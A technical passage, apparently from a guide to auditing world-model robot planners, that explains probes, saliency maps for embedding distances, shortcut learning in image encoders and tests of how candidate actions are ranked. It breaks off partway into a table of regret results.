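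Another way to estimate how much of an embedding reflects known attributes is to predict the embedding from those attributes. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, did this with cartoon scenes of people and animals. An ordinary probe on DINOv3's summary vector recovered their positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the embedding. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, the probe's $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variation explained by position fell from 25.7% to 16.9%. The encoder with the best position probe could therefore be one in which position explains less of the embedding. The reverse regression also misses curved responses, so in a case like TwoRoom the explained share could be low even if position caused most of the variation.

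### High scores for the wrong reason

A probe may read something that is only correlated with the attribute. In robot recordings, the mug spends much of its time in the gripper, so a probe for the mug's position can score well by locating the gripper. Pairs of scenes that differ in only one attribute reveal this quickly. Moving only the mug by 2 cm should change the probe's reading by 2 cm, and moving only the arm or dimming the lamp should leave the reading unchanged.

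When new pairs are hard to make, shuffling the labels can help test what a probe detects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model's internal state will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe might have detected only how early a state came. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels. An auditor could likewise shuffle the "hand" labels among pictures with the same arm position and retrain the probe. If it scores just as well, the original was probably detecting arm position.

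A powerful probe can also learn the labels by itself, with little help from what the embedding records about the attribute. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, which uses random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

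For robot pictures, the auditor could give each table a random label shared by all its pictures. Suppose a hand probe is 95% accurate, and the same kind of probe learns the random table labels with 90% accuracy. Then much of the hand probe's accuracy could come from recognising tables where hands often appeared. Testing on new tables removes this advantage.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe is bad, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% when each word was assigned a random part of speech, even though a separate test suggested that the probe learned little by itself. An embedding that identifies the word already contains the information needed to look up its random label. The same is true of an embedding that identifies the table.

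An untrained encoder gives another baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues used random weights in the DINOv3 network and could still recover positions with an $R^2$ of 0.33, or 0.66 after tuning the penalty. A mug probe with an $R^2$ of 0.7 would therefore be weak evidence that the encoder learned anything about mugs in training.

Finally, a probe that works on encoded photographs may fail on the world model's predictions, which the planner scores. Singh found that the step-counting network's error rose by 3% on embeddings predicted by one world model and by 74% on those predicted by another. With the second world model, the linear position probe led to much better plans than the step-counting network, even after Singh retrained the network on predicted embeddings. The auditor should also run the probe on predictions and compare its readings with the mug's actual position after the arm carries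 out the actions.

### Low scores when the information is there

A linear probe can also miss an attribute that the embedding fully encodes. Suppose two numbers in the embedding are the cosine and sine of the angle of the mug's handle, which together determine the angle. If all angles are equally common, a linear probe that predicts the angle in degrees reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.61, because it can't reproduce the jump from 359° to 0°. Training the probe to predict the sine and cosine instead raises $R^2$ to 1.

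For other attributes, the auditor can try a small neural network as the probe. On the final, most invariant layer of SimCLR, Rashtchian and colleagues' linear probe classified 72% of the alterations correctly, while a network with one large hidden layer classified 83% correctly. Linear and neural-network probes also give different results on world models. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a change in training that made position in TwoRoom harder to read with a linear probe but easier with a neural network. A supplier who reported only linear scores would have concluded that the new encoder had lost information.

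A nonlinear probe has no single row space, so the split into two parts no longer applies. Matched pairs still work because they need only the two embeddings and the planner's distance formula. They are also the best check when a probe for hands fails. If adding a hand moves the embedding clearly further than repeat shots do, the embedding contains some trace of the hand, and a probe with more training pictures may succeed. If it moves the embedding no further than repeat shots do, and a nonlinear probe can't tell the pictures apart either, the robot needs another encoder or a separate sensor to detect hands.

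## Saliency maps for a distance between two images

Matched pairs and probes test only the changes someone thought to list. A saliency map is a picture showing how much each image region contributed to a number the network computed. It can reveal changes nobody listed, such as a price sticker on the tray.

Most saliency methods explain one class score for one image, for example by marking the pixels that led a classifier to label it "dog". A distance depends on two images, and *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues, 2019) points out that replacing one can change which parts of the other matter. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because a similarity score multiplies features of one input by features of the other, so a full explanation needs a score for each pair of features. Most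 of the methods below were developed to explain similarity between photographs, X-rays or sentences, and need some adapting for a planner.

### Reading the distance patch by patch

The simplest map for a patch grid colours each patch by its share of the squared distance, $\|z_i - z_{g,i}\|^2$. It needs no extra encoder runs and also works on a world model's predicted embedding, which has no corresponding image.

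Attention, a step in every layer of a vision transformer, mixes information between patches. Each patch also receives information from a summary vector for the whole picture. A bright spot on the map can therefore come from something elsewhere in the scene. Opitz and colleagues give the same warning about matching word vectors from a text encoder's last layer.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in the largest DINOv2 encoder. About 2% of its patch vectors, mostly from plain background areas, were roughly ten times as long as the others. A simple classifier given one of these long vectors could name the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary vector. The long vectors held less information about their own patch's position and pixels.

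Squaring makes this worse. If every patch vector changes by the same fraction of its length, a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance. The 2% of vectors that are long would supply about two thirds of the total, and the map would show a few bright dots on a blank wall. The effect is smaller if the planner rescales the vectors before comparing them.

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, used 100 photographs to trace one cause of these unusually long patch vectors in the second-largest DINOv2 model they studied. The affected patches first took in a lot of information from the summary vector, and their vectors grew sharply a few layers later. Blocking this flow of information reduced their average length from 523 to 124, but reduced that of foreground patches only from 57 to 51.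 Blocking it during an audit would give a cleaner map, but the map would describe a different encoder from the one on the robot.

Some encoders don't have this problem. Darcet and colleagues saw long vectors only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also reports none in the output of the small version, whose vectors have 384 numbers, as in DINO-WM. But the 2026 paper reports them in some other small models, so it is worth plotting the vector lengths before trusting a patch map.

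### Covering a region, or swapping in the goal's version

Occlusion works with any encoder and any distance formula. The auditor covers part of the current image, encodes it again and records how much the distance to the goal image changes. Covering random sets of regions also detects effects that depend on several regions together.

In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) map which parts of one picture affect its distance to another. They apply 1,000 random masks on an 8 × 8 grid to the first picture, each hiding about half of it, and leave the other unchanged. They then rank the masked pictures by distance, add up the masks from the top 10% and subtract those from the bottom 10%. For a bee compared with a fly, the map showed that the wings reduced the distance and the stripes increased it.

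The fraction of the image that the masks leave visible can change which regions the saliency map highlights. When Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when the masks left 10% of the picture or less visible, and the car's body when they left 20% to 90% visible. This is understandable, since a wheel on its own could belong to a bicycle, but an auditor who tried only one setting would have missed one of the two results. Random masks also add noise, so the auditor should repeat the map with new ones.

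Covering regions in only one picture usually works better than covering them in both. Plummer and colleagues give the example of two garments that match because both have a special button. Hiding one button lowers the similarity, but hiding both makes the garments match again. In their tests on fashion pictures, random masking found the important regions better when the other picture stayed fixed. On animal pictures, the difference was small and depended on the measure.

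Placing a grey square over part of an image hides content, but it also adds the square itself. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders on picture collages, covering one quarter of each collage with black, grey, white, blur or random pixels. This generally moved the embeddings further from those of ordinary pictures than removing the same content directly from the embedding did. Part of an occlusion score may therefore measure the encoder's response to an odd-looking patch.

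The mug robot's camera is fixed, so the auditor can use a more natural filler, copying the same region from the goal picture into the current one and measuring how far the distance falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mug stands beside the tray and the squared distance is 100. Replacing the area beside the tray removes the mug and lowers the squared distance by 30. Replacing only the tray area adds a second mug and lowers it by 45. Replacing both makes the pictures identical and lowers it by 100. The remaining 25 comes from replacing the two regions together, so a map with one score per region can't properly assign it to either.

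### Following the gradient

A gradient shows how a small change in each pixel would affect a number the network computes. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) adapts this idea to pairs of pictures. The method scales each embedding to length 1 and gives each of its numbers a weight, based on the values $f_1$ and $f_2$ at that position in the two embeddings. For two pictures that should match, the weight is $1 - |f_1 - f_2|$, so values of 0.80 and 0.78 give a weight of 0.98. For two that should differ, the weight is $|f_1 - f_2|$, so 0.99 and 0.01 also give 0.98. The method then takes the weighted sum of the numbers in each embedding and uses its gradient to highlight regions in an earlier layer.

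This map explains the weighted sum, which is not the planner's distance. For a squared cost, an auditor can differentiate the distance itself:

$$\nabla_x \|z - z_g\|^2 = 2J^\top(z - z_g)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the embedding changes with each pixel. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the current picture, not the effect of taking the mug away. It can also be noisy; Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, note that gradients become more erratic and less informative as networks get deeper.

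Integrated gradients reduce the first problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference picture to the current one. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) rules the method out for comparisons between two inputs, because it gives scores to single features. But a planner's goal picture stays fixed while it plans, so the goal distance is an ordinary function of one picture. With the goal picture $x_g$ as the reference, pixel $i$ gets the score

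$$S_i = (x - x_g)_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x_g + \alpha(x - x_g)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the full goal distance because the distance from the goal picture to itself is zero. A pixel that is the same in both pictures scores zero. However, the pictures along the path are cross-fades that show two half-transparent mugs, and the encoder may respond to them strangely. The map also can't show which part of the goal picture each region is compared with.

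### Scoring pairs of regions

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended integrated gradients to two inputs. Their integrated Jacobians explain a dot product, $z\cdot z_g$, which is large when two embeddings are long and point in similar directions. For inputs $x$ and $x_g$ with references $r$ and $r_g$, the score for feature $i$ of one and feature $j$ of the other is

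$$A_{ij} = (x - r)_i\,\big(\bar J^\top \bar J_g\big)_{ij}\,(x_g - r_g)_j$$

where $\bar J$ and $\bar J_g$ are Jacobians averaged along the paths from the references. Möller and colleagues used the method on sentences, and in one example it matched "not good" with "bad". Applied to CLIP, it gives a score to each pair of a word and an image patch.

The scores add up exactly to the dot product only if the references have an embedding of zero. Möller and colleagues arranged this by shifting every embedding, which changes the dot products, so they had to retrain their encoders. The exact method should work without retraining on the encoder of a planner that uses Euclidean distance to the goal, because subtracting the same vector from both embeddings leaves their difference unchanged.

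BiLRP, the method of Eberle and colleagues, starts from the same dot product and works backwards through the network. At the top layer, each number in the embedding contributes its value in one picture times its value in the other. The method then passes these contributions down, one layer at a time, to pairs of neurons:

$$R_{jj'} = \sum_{k,k'} \frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{j,j'} z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}\,R_{kk'}$$

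Here $R_{kk'}$ is the joint contribution of neuron $k$ in one picture and neuron $k'$ in the other, and $z_{jk}$ is how much neuron $j$ in the layer below fed into neuron $k$. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 for the current picture (2 from the tray and 1 from the mug) and 2 for the goal picture (all from the tray). The product is 6, of which the rule gives 4 to the tray–tray pair and 2 to the mug–tray pair.

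Tracking every pair of neurons would take too much memory. Eberle and colleagues prove that running the one-picture version, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), separately for each number in the embedding gives the same answer:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x, x_g) = \sum_{m} \text{LRP}(f_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(f_m, x_g)$$

where $f_m$ is the $m$-th number in the embedding and $\otimes$ multiplies every score for one picture by every score for the other. The output is a table of pairs, usually drawn as lines joining regions of the two pictures. For two pictures of 14 × 14 patches, the table has 38,416 entries, so people normally draw only the strongest.

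The entries are guaranteed to add up to the dot product only in networks with rectified units and no bias terms. DINOv2 and V-JEPA are transformers, so the auditor should check the total. Both pairwise methods can also be slow, because they need a backward pass through the network for each number in each embedding. That is 384 passes for LeWorldModel's pooled vectors but about 150,000 for DINO-WM's grids, and integrated Jacobians multiply this by the number of steps along the path. Eberle and colleagues save time by projecting the embedding onto fewer numbers, which can change the distance slightly.

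### From similarity to squared distance

A squared distance contains a dot product and two more terms:

$$\|a - b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$$

Let $a$ be the embedding of the current picture and $b$ the embedding of the goal picture. The self-term $\|a\|^2$ is the dot product of $a$ with itself. It rises with everything the encoder detects in the current picture, whether or not the goal picture contains it. The goal's self-term $\|b\|^2$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

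Leaving out the self-terms can hide an added object. Suppose an embedding has one number for the mug and one for a hand. The goal picture, which has no hand, has $b = (2, 0)$, and the current picture, with a hand, has $a = (2, 3)$. The dot product is 4 and comes entirely from the mug, so a similarity map shows nothing at the hand. The squared distance is $13 + 4 - 8 = 9$ and comes entirely from the hand.

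The auditor therefore has to explain all three terms. Splitting the cross-term equally can give a single map per picture, with $a\cdot(a-b)$ for the current picture and $b\cdot(b-a)$ for the goal picture. In the example, the current picture's mug gets $4 - 4 = 0$ and the hand gets $9 - 0 = 9$. This formula doesn't apply to an L1 cost like V-JEPA 2-AC's, but occlusion and integrated gradients still work.

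### The Clever Hans study

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in encoders trained without task labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, reports that it later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

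The researchers began with chest X-rays and PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID from one hospital with 535 from a mixed public collection, of which 342 showed COVID. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally. It classified every test X-ray from the hospital correctly, but its accuracy on the mixed collection was 75.2%, and it incorrectly labeled 40% of that collection's X-rays without COVID as showing it.

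BiLRP showed that the similarity between pairs of COVID X-rays came from text labels printed on both pictures, not from the lungs. The hospital's X-rays had their own labels, usually in the upper right corner, which the classifier treated as evidence against COVID. X-rays without COVID in the mixed collection lacked those labels, so the classifier often misclassified them. The 40% figure comes from only 25 test pictures, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 21% to 61%, but even 21% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool.

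Kauffmann and colleagues then studied general-purpose encoders using photographs of trucks. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score depended on a text logo in the lower left corner, while the scores from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained on altered copies of pictures, depended on the truck. To test this, the researchers added a logo to every picture. A classifier's accuracy with CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. With SimCLR it went from 74.8% to 74.5%, and with Barlow Twins it stayed at 80.2%. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised CLIP's accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%.

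In photographs of people holding fish, all three encoders responded to the people and not the fish, and CLIP responded especially to faces. When the researchers kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the types of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR, from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins and from 86.5% to 83.8% with CLIP. The drop is weaker evidence than the logo test, because photographs with people may differ in other ways, and a network trained on labels also lost two points.

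These results are a good reason to keep labels and bystanders out of the mug robot's goal image. If the encoder gives a person's face or sleeve a large weight, the planner may rank outcomes higher when that person is still standing there.

Another of the study's experiments used an actual distance. It detected factory defects by measuring the squared pixel distance from a new picture to pictures of good products. The maps mostly marked the real defects, but part of the score came from fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers switched to a smoother way of shrinking the pictures, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%, and the detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. With absolute differences instead of squared ones, the same switch lowered the F1 score more, from 0.93 to 0.74. That fits the earlier mug-and-lamp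 calculation, in which absolute differences gave more weight to faint changes spread over the whole picture.

### Where a map can mislead

A saliency map shows where the distance comes from but not which attribute is responsible. If the map highlights a person's face, the cause could be the lamp shining on it or a change of expression. Plummer and colleagues give the example of a ring and a necklace that match because of their colour. A map that highlights the necklace is correct but of little use, because it doesn't show that colour is the reason for the match.

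They also asked 59 people to guess which of two pictures a similarity model had rated closer to a third. For fashion pictures, people were right 66.0% of the time without an explanation and 56.7% with saliency maps, yet everyone who saw the maps called them helpful. For animal pictures, accuracy was 42.0% without an explanation and 53.8% with the maps. The groups were small, so these differences may be partly chance, but people's finding the maps helpful did not prove that they understood the model.

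Roberts and colleagues try to identify the missing attribute. They train a network to break embeddings into about 1,500 recurring directions, called concepts, then remove one concept at a time and measure the change in similarity or Euclidean distance. A simple model could predict most of the variation in both scores from these measurements. The concepts have no names, so a person still has to guess what each one means from example pictures.

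A convincing map may also have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and redrawing the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. Another check retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed, and many produced sensible outlines of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than chance. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed.

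Some image-comparison methods have done better. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) reports that its random-masking method produced nonsense maps when the researchers loaded weights from an unrelated task. *GAM* (2021), which covers both similarity and classification, passed both checks, though its published examples are maps for single classes. Meijer and Bos found that their maps changed almost completely when they shuffled the layers one after another. Shuffling a single layer sometimes changed the maps much less, and in one case the new map's rank correlation with the original was 0.92.

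If two images differ only in the position of a mug, even an untrained encoder's distance between them comes from the mug, because only those pixels changed. A saliency map that highlights the mug is then correct, but it is not evidence that the trained encoder recognises mugs. Comparing the trained and untrained encoders' maps is more informative when several things differ between the images, such as the mug, a lamp and a sticker.

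The most dangerous error is a required change that the encoder does not detect, because it leaves no mark on the map. If the encoder does not detect a hand under the gripper, the hand adds nothing to the distance, and its part of the map is as blank as empty table. The auditor therefore has to check that every required change shows up on the map. Even when a change does show up, its effects in different patches can cancel in the total distance. Subtracting the patch map without the hand from the one with it shows where the distance rose and where it fell, even if the total is unchanged.

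### Testing what the map suggests

Opitz and colleagues advise against treating any of these explanations as the only true one. They recommend using each as a separate piece of evidence and a source of hypotheses. In an audit, each map therefore provides a hypothesis to test with a matched pair, photographed or edited as described earlier.

Suppose the squared distance is 100, and the map attributes 25 of it to a price sticker that is on the tray but not in the goal picture. If the map is right, peeling off the sticker should lower the squared distance to about 75. The auditor should write down this number before taking the new photograph. A result of 76 supports the map for this scene. A result of 98 shows that the sticker matters little, perhaps because its patches were carrying information about something else.

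When several attributes share a region, each needs its own pair of images. For the face, one pair would change only the lamp and another only the expression. A region that is blank in the saliency map also needs a pair if it contains something on the required list. For example, the auditor photographs the table with and without the hand and checks whether the goal distance rises.

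## Checking whether the movement changes the planner's choice

A scene change that adds the same amount to every candidate's goal distance doesn't alter the planner's choice, so the auditor has to check how each change shifts the candidates' distances relative to each other.

### When a shift reorders the candidates

Suppose a scene change adds the same displacement $\delta$ to every predicted embedding. Let $z_i$ be the prediction for candidate $i$ and $C_i$ its squared distance to the goal. The new distance is

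$$C_i' = \|z_i + \delta - z_g\|^2 = C_i + 2\delta\cdot(z_i - z_g) + \|\delta\|^2$$

Subtracting the same expression for candidate $j$ removes both $\|\delta\|^2$ and the goal:

$$C_i' - C_j' = (C_i - C_j) + 2\delta\cdot(z_i - z_j)$$

The gap between the two candidates shifts by $2\delta\cdot(z_i - z_j)$. Their ranking reverses only if this shift has the opposite sign to the old gap and a larger magnitude.

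In an invented example, each embedding has two numbers and the goal is at $(0, 0)$. Candidate A puts the mug on the tray's edge and has the embedding $(1, 2)$. Candidate B leaves the mug beside the tray and has the embedding $(3, 0)$.

| Scene change | $\delta$ | Cost of A | Cost of B | A minus B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 5 | 9 | −4 | A |
| Lamp dimmed | (3, 3) | 41 | 45 | −4 | A |
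| Lamp moved | (0, 3) | 26 | 18 | +8 | B |

Dimming the lamp shifts the embeddings further than moving it does, but the shift is at right angles to the difference between A and B. It adds 36 to both costs, so the planner's choice stays the same. Moving the lamp adds 21 to A's cost and only 9 to B's, so the planner switches to B and leaves the mug beside the tray.

Adding $\delta$ to every prediction has the same effect as moving the goal embedding to $z_g - \delta$, so the planner aims at a slightly wrong target. This usually matters little while the candidates' distances to the goal are much larger than the length of $\delta$, but it can decide the outcome over the last few centimetres. The auditor should therefore test the lamp both at the start of the task and near the goal.

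Real displacements are rarely the same for every candidate. For example, an arm that moves over a person's hand hides it from the camera, while an arm that lifts away leaves it in view. The formula also doesn't hold for an L1 cost. The auditor still has to measure the ranking, although the formula explains why the size of a movement poorly predicts its consequences.

### The ranking test

The auditor fixes the robot's state, the goal image and one list of candidate action sequences, then changes one factor in the scene. The world model runs every candidate from both pictures in the matched pair, which gives two sets of goal distances for the same list. Keeping the list fixed removes the randomness of the search. Three numbers describe the result:

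- **First-action agreement** is the share of scenes in which the top candidate starts with the same action before and after the change. For an arm, "the same" needs a tolerance, such as gripper movements within 2 mm of each other.
- **Rank correlation** compares the two orders over the whole list.
- **Pair reversals** are the share of candidate pairs that swap places. A list of 300 candidates has 44,850 pairs.

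Repeat shots of an unchanged scene give the baseline for all three. A required change, by contrast, should alter the planner's choice. With a hand under the gripper, for example, the first action should change to stopping. The list therefore has to include a sequence in which the arm holds still, since the planner can only choose from the sequences it is given.

The test should also score the same predicted step as the planner and replan as often. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that score the end of a long plan but carry out only its beginning before replanning. Scoring the end of the executed part instead fixed planning in block-pushing and TwoRoom. An audit report should state which predicted step the planner scores and how often it replans.

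A fixed list of candidates tests only one round of the search. In the full planner, a small reordering in the first round changes where the second round draws its candidates. The auditor should therefore rerun the whole search several times on the pairs where the ranking changed, and on every pair with a required change.

### A stable ranking can still be a bad one

Shi and colleagues ran the fixed-list test in MiniGrid, the grid world with a wandering blue ball. In each of 50 groups, they kept the agent, the goal image and 300 ten-step candidates the same and changed only the surroundings. They compared four cost functions, then measured the planner's success with each one in a separate set of 50 episodes.

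| Planning cost | First-action agreement | Rank correlation | Pair reversals | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 40% | 0.746 | 19.1% | 20% |
| Projected embedding | 90% | 0.975 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Projected embedding plus state training | 72% | 0.971 | 5.5% | 10% |
| Decoded position only | 62% | 0.935 | 7.8% | 22% |

The projected embedding comes from a small network trained to keep information about the agent's movement and discard information about the ball's. The planner's first action was much more stable with this embedding than with the full one. With the full embedding, the ball changed the first action in 60% of the groups, even though it has no bearing on the task. The agent has only four actions, so even two random choices would agree about a quarter of the time.

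Using the projected cost made the planner's choices more stable, raising agreement from 40% to 90%, but brought no visible benefit in reaching the goal. The agent succeeded in 6 of 50 episodes with the projected cost and 10 with the full embedding. A gap of four episodes could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the projection made planning worse. High agreement doesn't guarantee good planning, since a cost that always favored turning left would score 100% without guiding the agent to its goal.

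The second and third rows also show why one measure isn't enough. Their rank correlations are almost identical, but first-action agreement differs by 18 points. This can happen because the correlation covers all 300 candidates, while the first action depends only on the top-ranked one.

### Does the distance follow progress at all?

Agreement only compares the planner's choices with each other. To judge whether those choices are good, the auditor needs an outside reference, such as the agent's actual distance from its goal.

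Singh made this comparison in TwoRoom, using a reproduction of LeWorldModel. He rendered the agent at recorded positions, encoded the pictures and compared 7,140 pairs.

| True distance (arena units) | Mean embedding distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 | −0.03 |
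| 120–150 | 20.6 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | falling |

The overall correlation was 0.426, and nearly all the useful signal came from the first 20 units. Beyond about 80 units the distance to the goal image was flat, and beyond about 120 it fell, so moving away from the goal could improve the planner's score. The fall was only about 4%, but a planner that ranks its options can act on any difference.

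The agent's failures fit this pattern. With goals 100 steps away, it reached every goal less than 60 units from its start, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures, it finished farther from the goal than it started.

These are the distant goals on which Singh's step-counting network, described earlier, raised success from 26% to 98%. With it, the planner reached 37 goals it had missed before and missed one it had reached. Only the cost function had changed, so the world model had not been the obstacle. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

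He also compared four trained models. The agent reached distant goals more often when the embedding distance ranked true distances more accurately. Rank correlations of 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42 corresponded to success rates of 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. Accuracy at predicting the next step did not reliably indicate planning success, since the model with the largest reported prediction error planned best. These results are suggestive, but they come from one simple environment and one training seed per model. The models also differed in several training settings at once, so the cause of the bad distances remains unknown.

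You and colleagues supply some of the missing breadth. They tested LeWorldModel on four tasks, with 300 start and goal pairs at each range, and repeated the work with two more training seeds. In all four tasks, the squared distance rose with physical distance only over a short range and then flattened. Their replacement cost encodes 5,000 training pictures, links each one to its close neighbours, and measures the shortest route through these links to the goal. These were the success rates at the longest range:

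| Task | Squared distance | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 81% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 35% | 51% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 13% | 28% |

The other seeds gave similar gains, except for a smaller one in TwoRoom, where one set of links contained shortcuts through the wall. A better distance almost solved the two tasks with smooth movement, but the two that involve contact with an object stayed difficult. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one that is holding it, and a robot handling a mug faces the same problem.

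### Goals beyond the end of the plan

A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can choose badly even when its distance measure is perfectly accurate. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested simulated manipulation tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects. From a point in an expert's recording, they mixed the expert's next actions with 100 random alternatives and checked whether the world model's predictions ranked the expert's actions near the top. With predictions five steps long, the expert's actions reliably ranked in the top 10% only for targets five to ten steps ahead, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps.

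They then replaced the world model with the simulator itself and the embedding distance with the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty. Useful actions sometimes lead away from the target at first, as when a gripper moves around a handle to grasp it. If the plan ends before the detour reduces the distance, those actions score badly. On one drawer-closing test with a distant target, the expert's actions ranked below about three quarters of the random ones.

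Singh and You and colleagues blame the shape of the embedding space, while Alrasheed and colleagues blame the mismatch between a short plan and a distant target. Both explanations can be right. A cost function that counts the remaining steps rewards a detour even in a short plan, which may be why Singh's replacement worked without a longer look ahead. Extending the predictions from five steps to thirty also helped, raising success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation, and supplying expert images five steps ahead raised it to 76%. V-JEPA 2-AC's intermediate images probably help for the same reason.

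### Checking candidates against what really happens

A more direct test is to score a list of candidates, carry out each one from the same starting state, and compare the planner's ranking with the ranking of the real outcomes. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* calls a distance aligned if it always puts the candidate with the better real outcome first. The distances don't have to match the real outcomes in size, since the planner uses only the order of the distances.

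The same paper works out when the order is safe. Suppose the embedding distance always lies between $\mu$ and $L$ times the real distance, and every predicted embedding is within $\epsilon$ of the correct one. If candidates $i$ and $j$ end at real distances $c_i$ and $c_j$ from the goal, $i$ is certain to rank ahead of $j$ when

$$\mu\,c_j > L\,c_i + 2\epsilon$$

With invented values of $\mu = 0.8$, $L = 1.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, a plan that leaves the mug 2 cm from its place is certain to beat only plans that leave it more than 4 cm away. It could lose to a plan that leaves the mug between 2 and 4 cm away.

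These close contests become more common as the search narrows. In block-pushing, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's distance and the real outcome was 0.40 for the first random candidates, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final best ones. Part of the disagreement may arise because the measure of real outcomes included the agent's speed, which a single goal picture can't show. Still, the drop suggests that the distance helps the planner find the right group of similar plans but is little help in choosing among them. An auditor who tests only random candidates will therefore get too favourable a result.

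The list can also be too easy or too uniform. When Alrasheed and colleagues compared five encoders, DINOv2 came first with random alternatives and short predictions, but fourth when the alternatives were slightly altered versions of the expert's own actions and the predictions reached the target. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), an improved version of LeWorldModel had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the simulator when the candidates' real outcomes were widely spread. The correlation was 0.12 on a harder task, but the candidates there typically moved the object by less than 3 pixels, so their outcomes barely differed. The auditor should report the spread of real outcomes next to any correlation.

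Some failures occur because the planner's list contains no good candidate. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave a planner perfect predictions but kept LeWorldModel's distance. In 86 of 87 failed TwoRoom episodes and 127 of 139 failed cube episodes, the recorded searches contained no candidate that reached the goal. When a search did contain successful candidates, the distance almost always ranked one of them first. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search is the weak point, but a misleading distance can itself steer the search away from good candidates over successive rounds. In tests by You and colleagues, using four times as many candidates raised success by at most about 3 points, far less than changing the cost did. To separate the two causes, an auditor can add to the list a recorded sequence that is known to work and see where it ranks.

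### Predicted embeddings are not encoded photographs

Singh's distance table and the matched pairs in earlier sections use embeddings of real or rendered pictures. The planner scores predictions instead. If $f_i$ is the embedding of the picture that candidate $i$ would really produce, and $e_i$ is the world model's error, then

$$C_i = \|f_i + e_i - z_g\|^2 = \|f_i - z_g\|^2 + 2e_i\cdot(f_i - z_g) + \|e_i\|^2$$

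A test on photographs measures only the first term. Even when that term ranks every outcome correctly, errors that differ between candidates can change the candidates' order.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured how much this matters. They took the last candidates from each search, carried them all out in a simulator, and scored them twice: once from the predicted embeddings and once from the embeddings of the pictures that resulted. Their measure, normalised regret, is 0 if the planner always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. These are the results for the planner from Terver and colleagues' study:

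| Task | Predicted embeddings | Embeddings of real outcomes |
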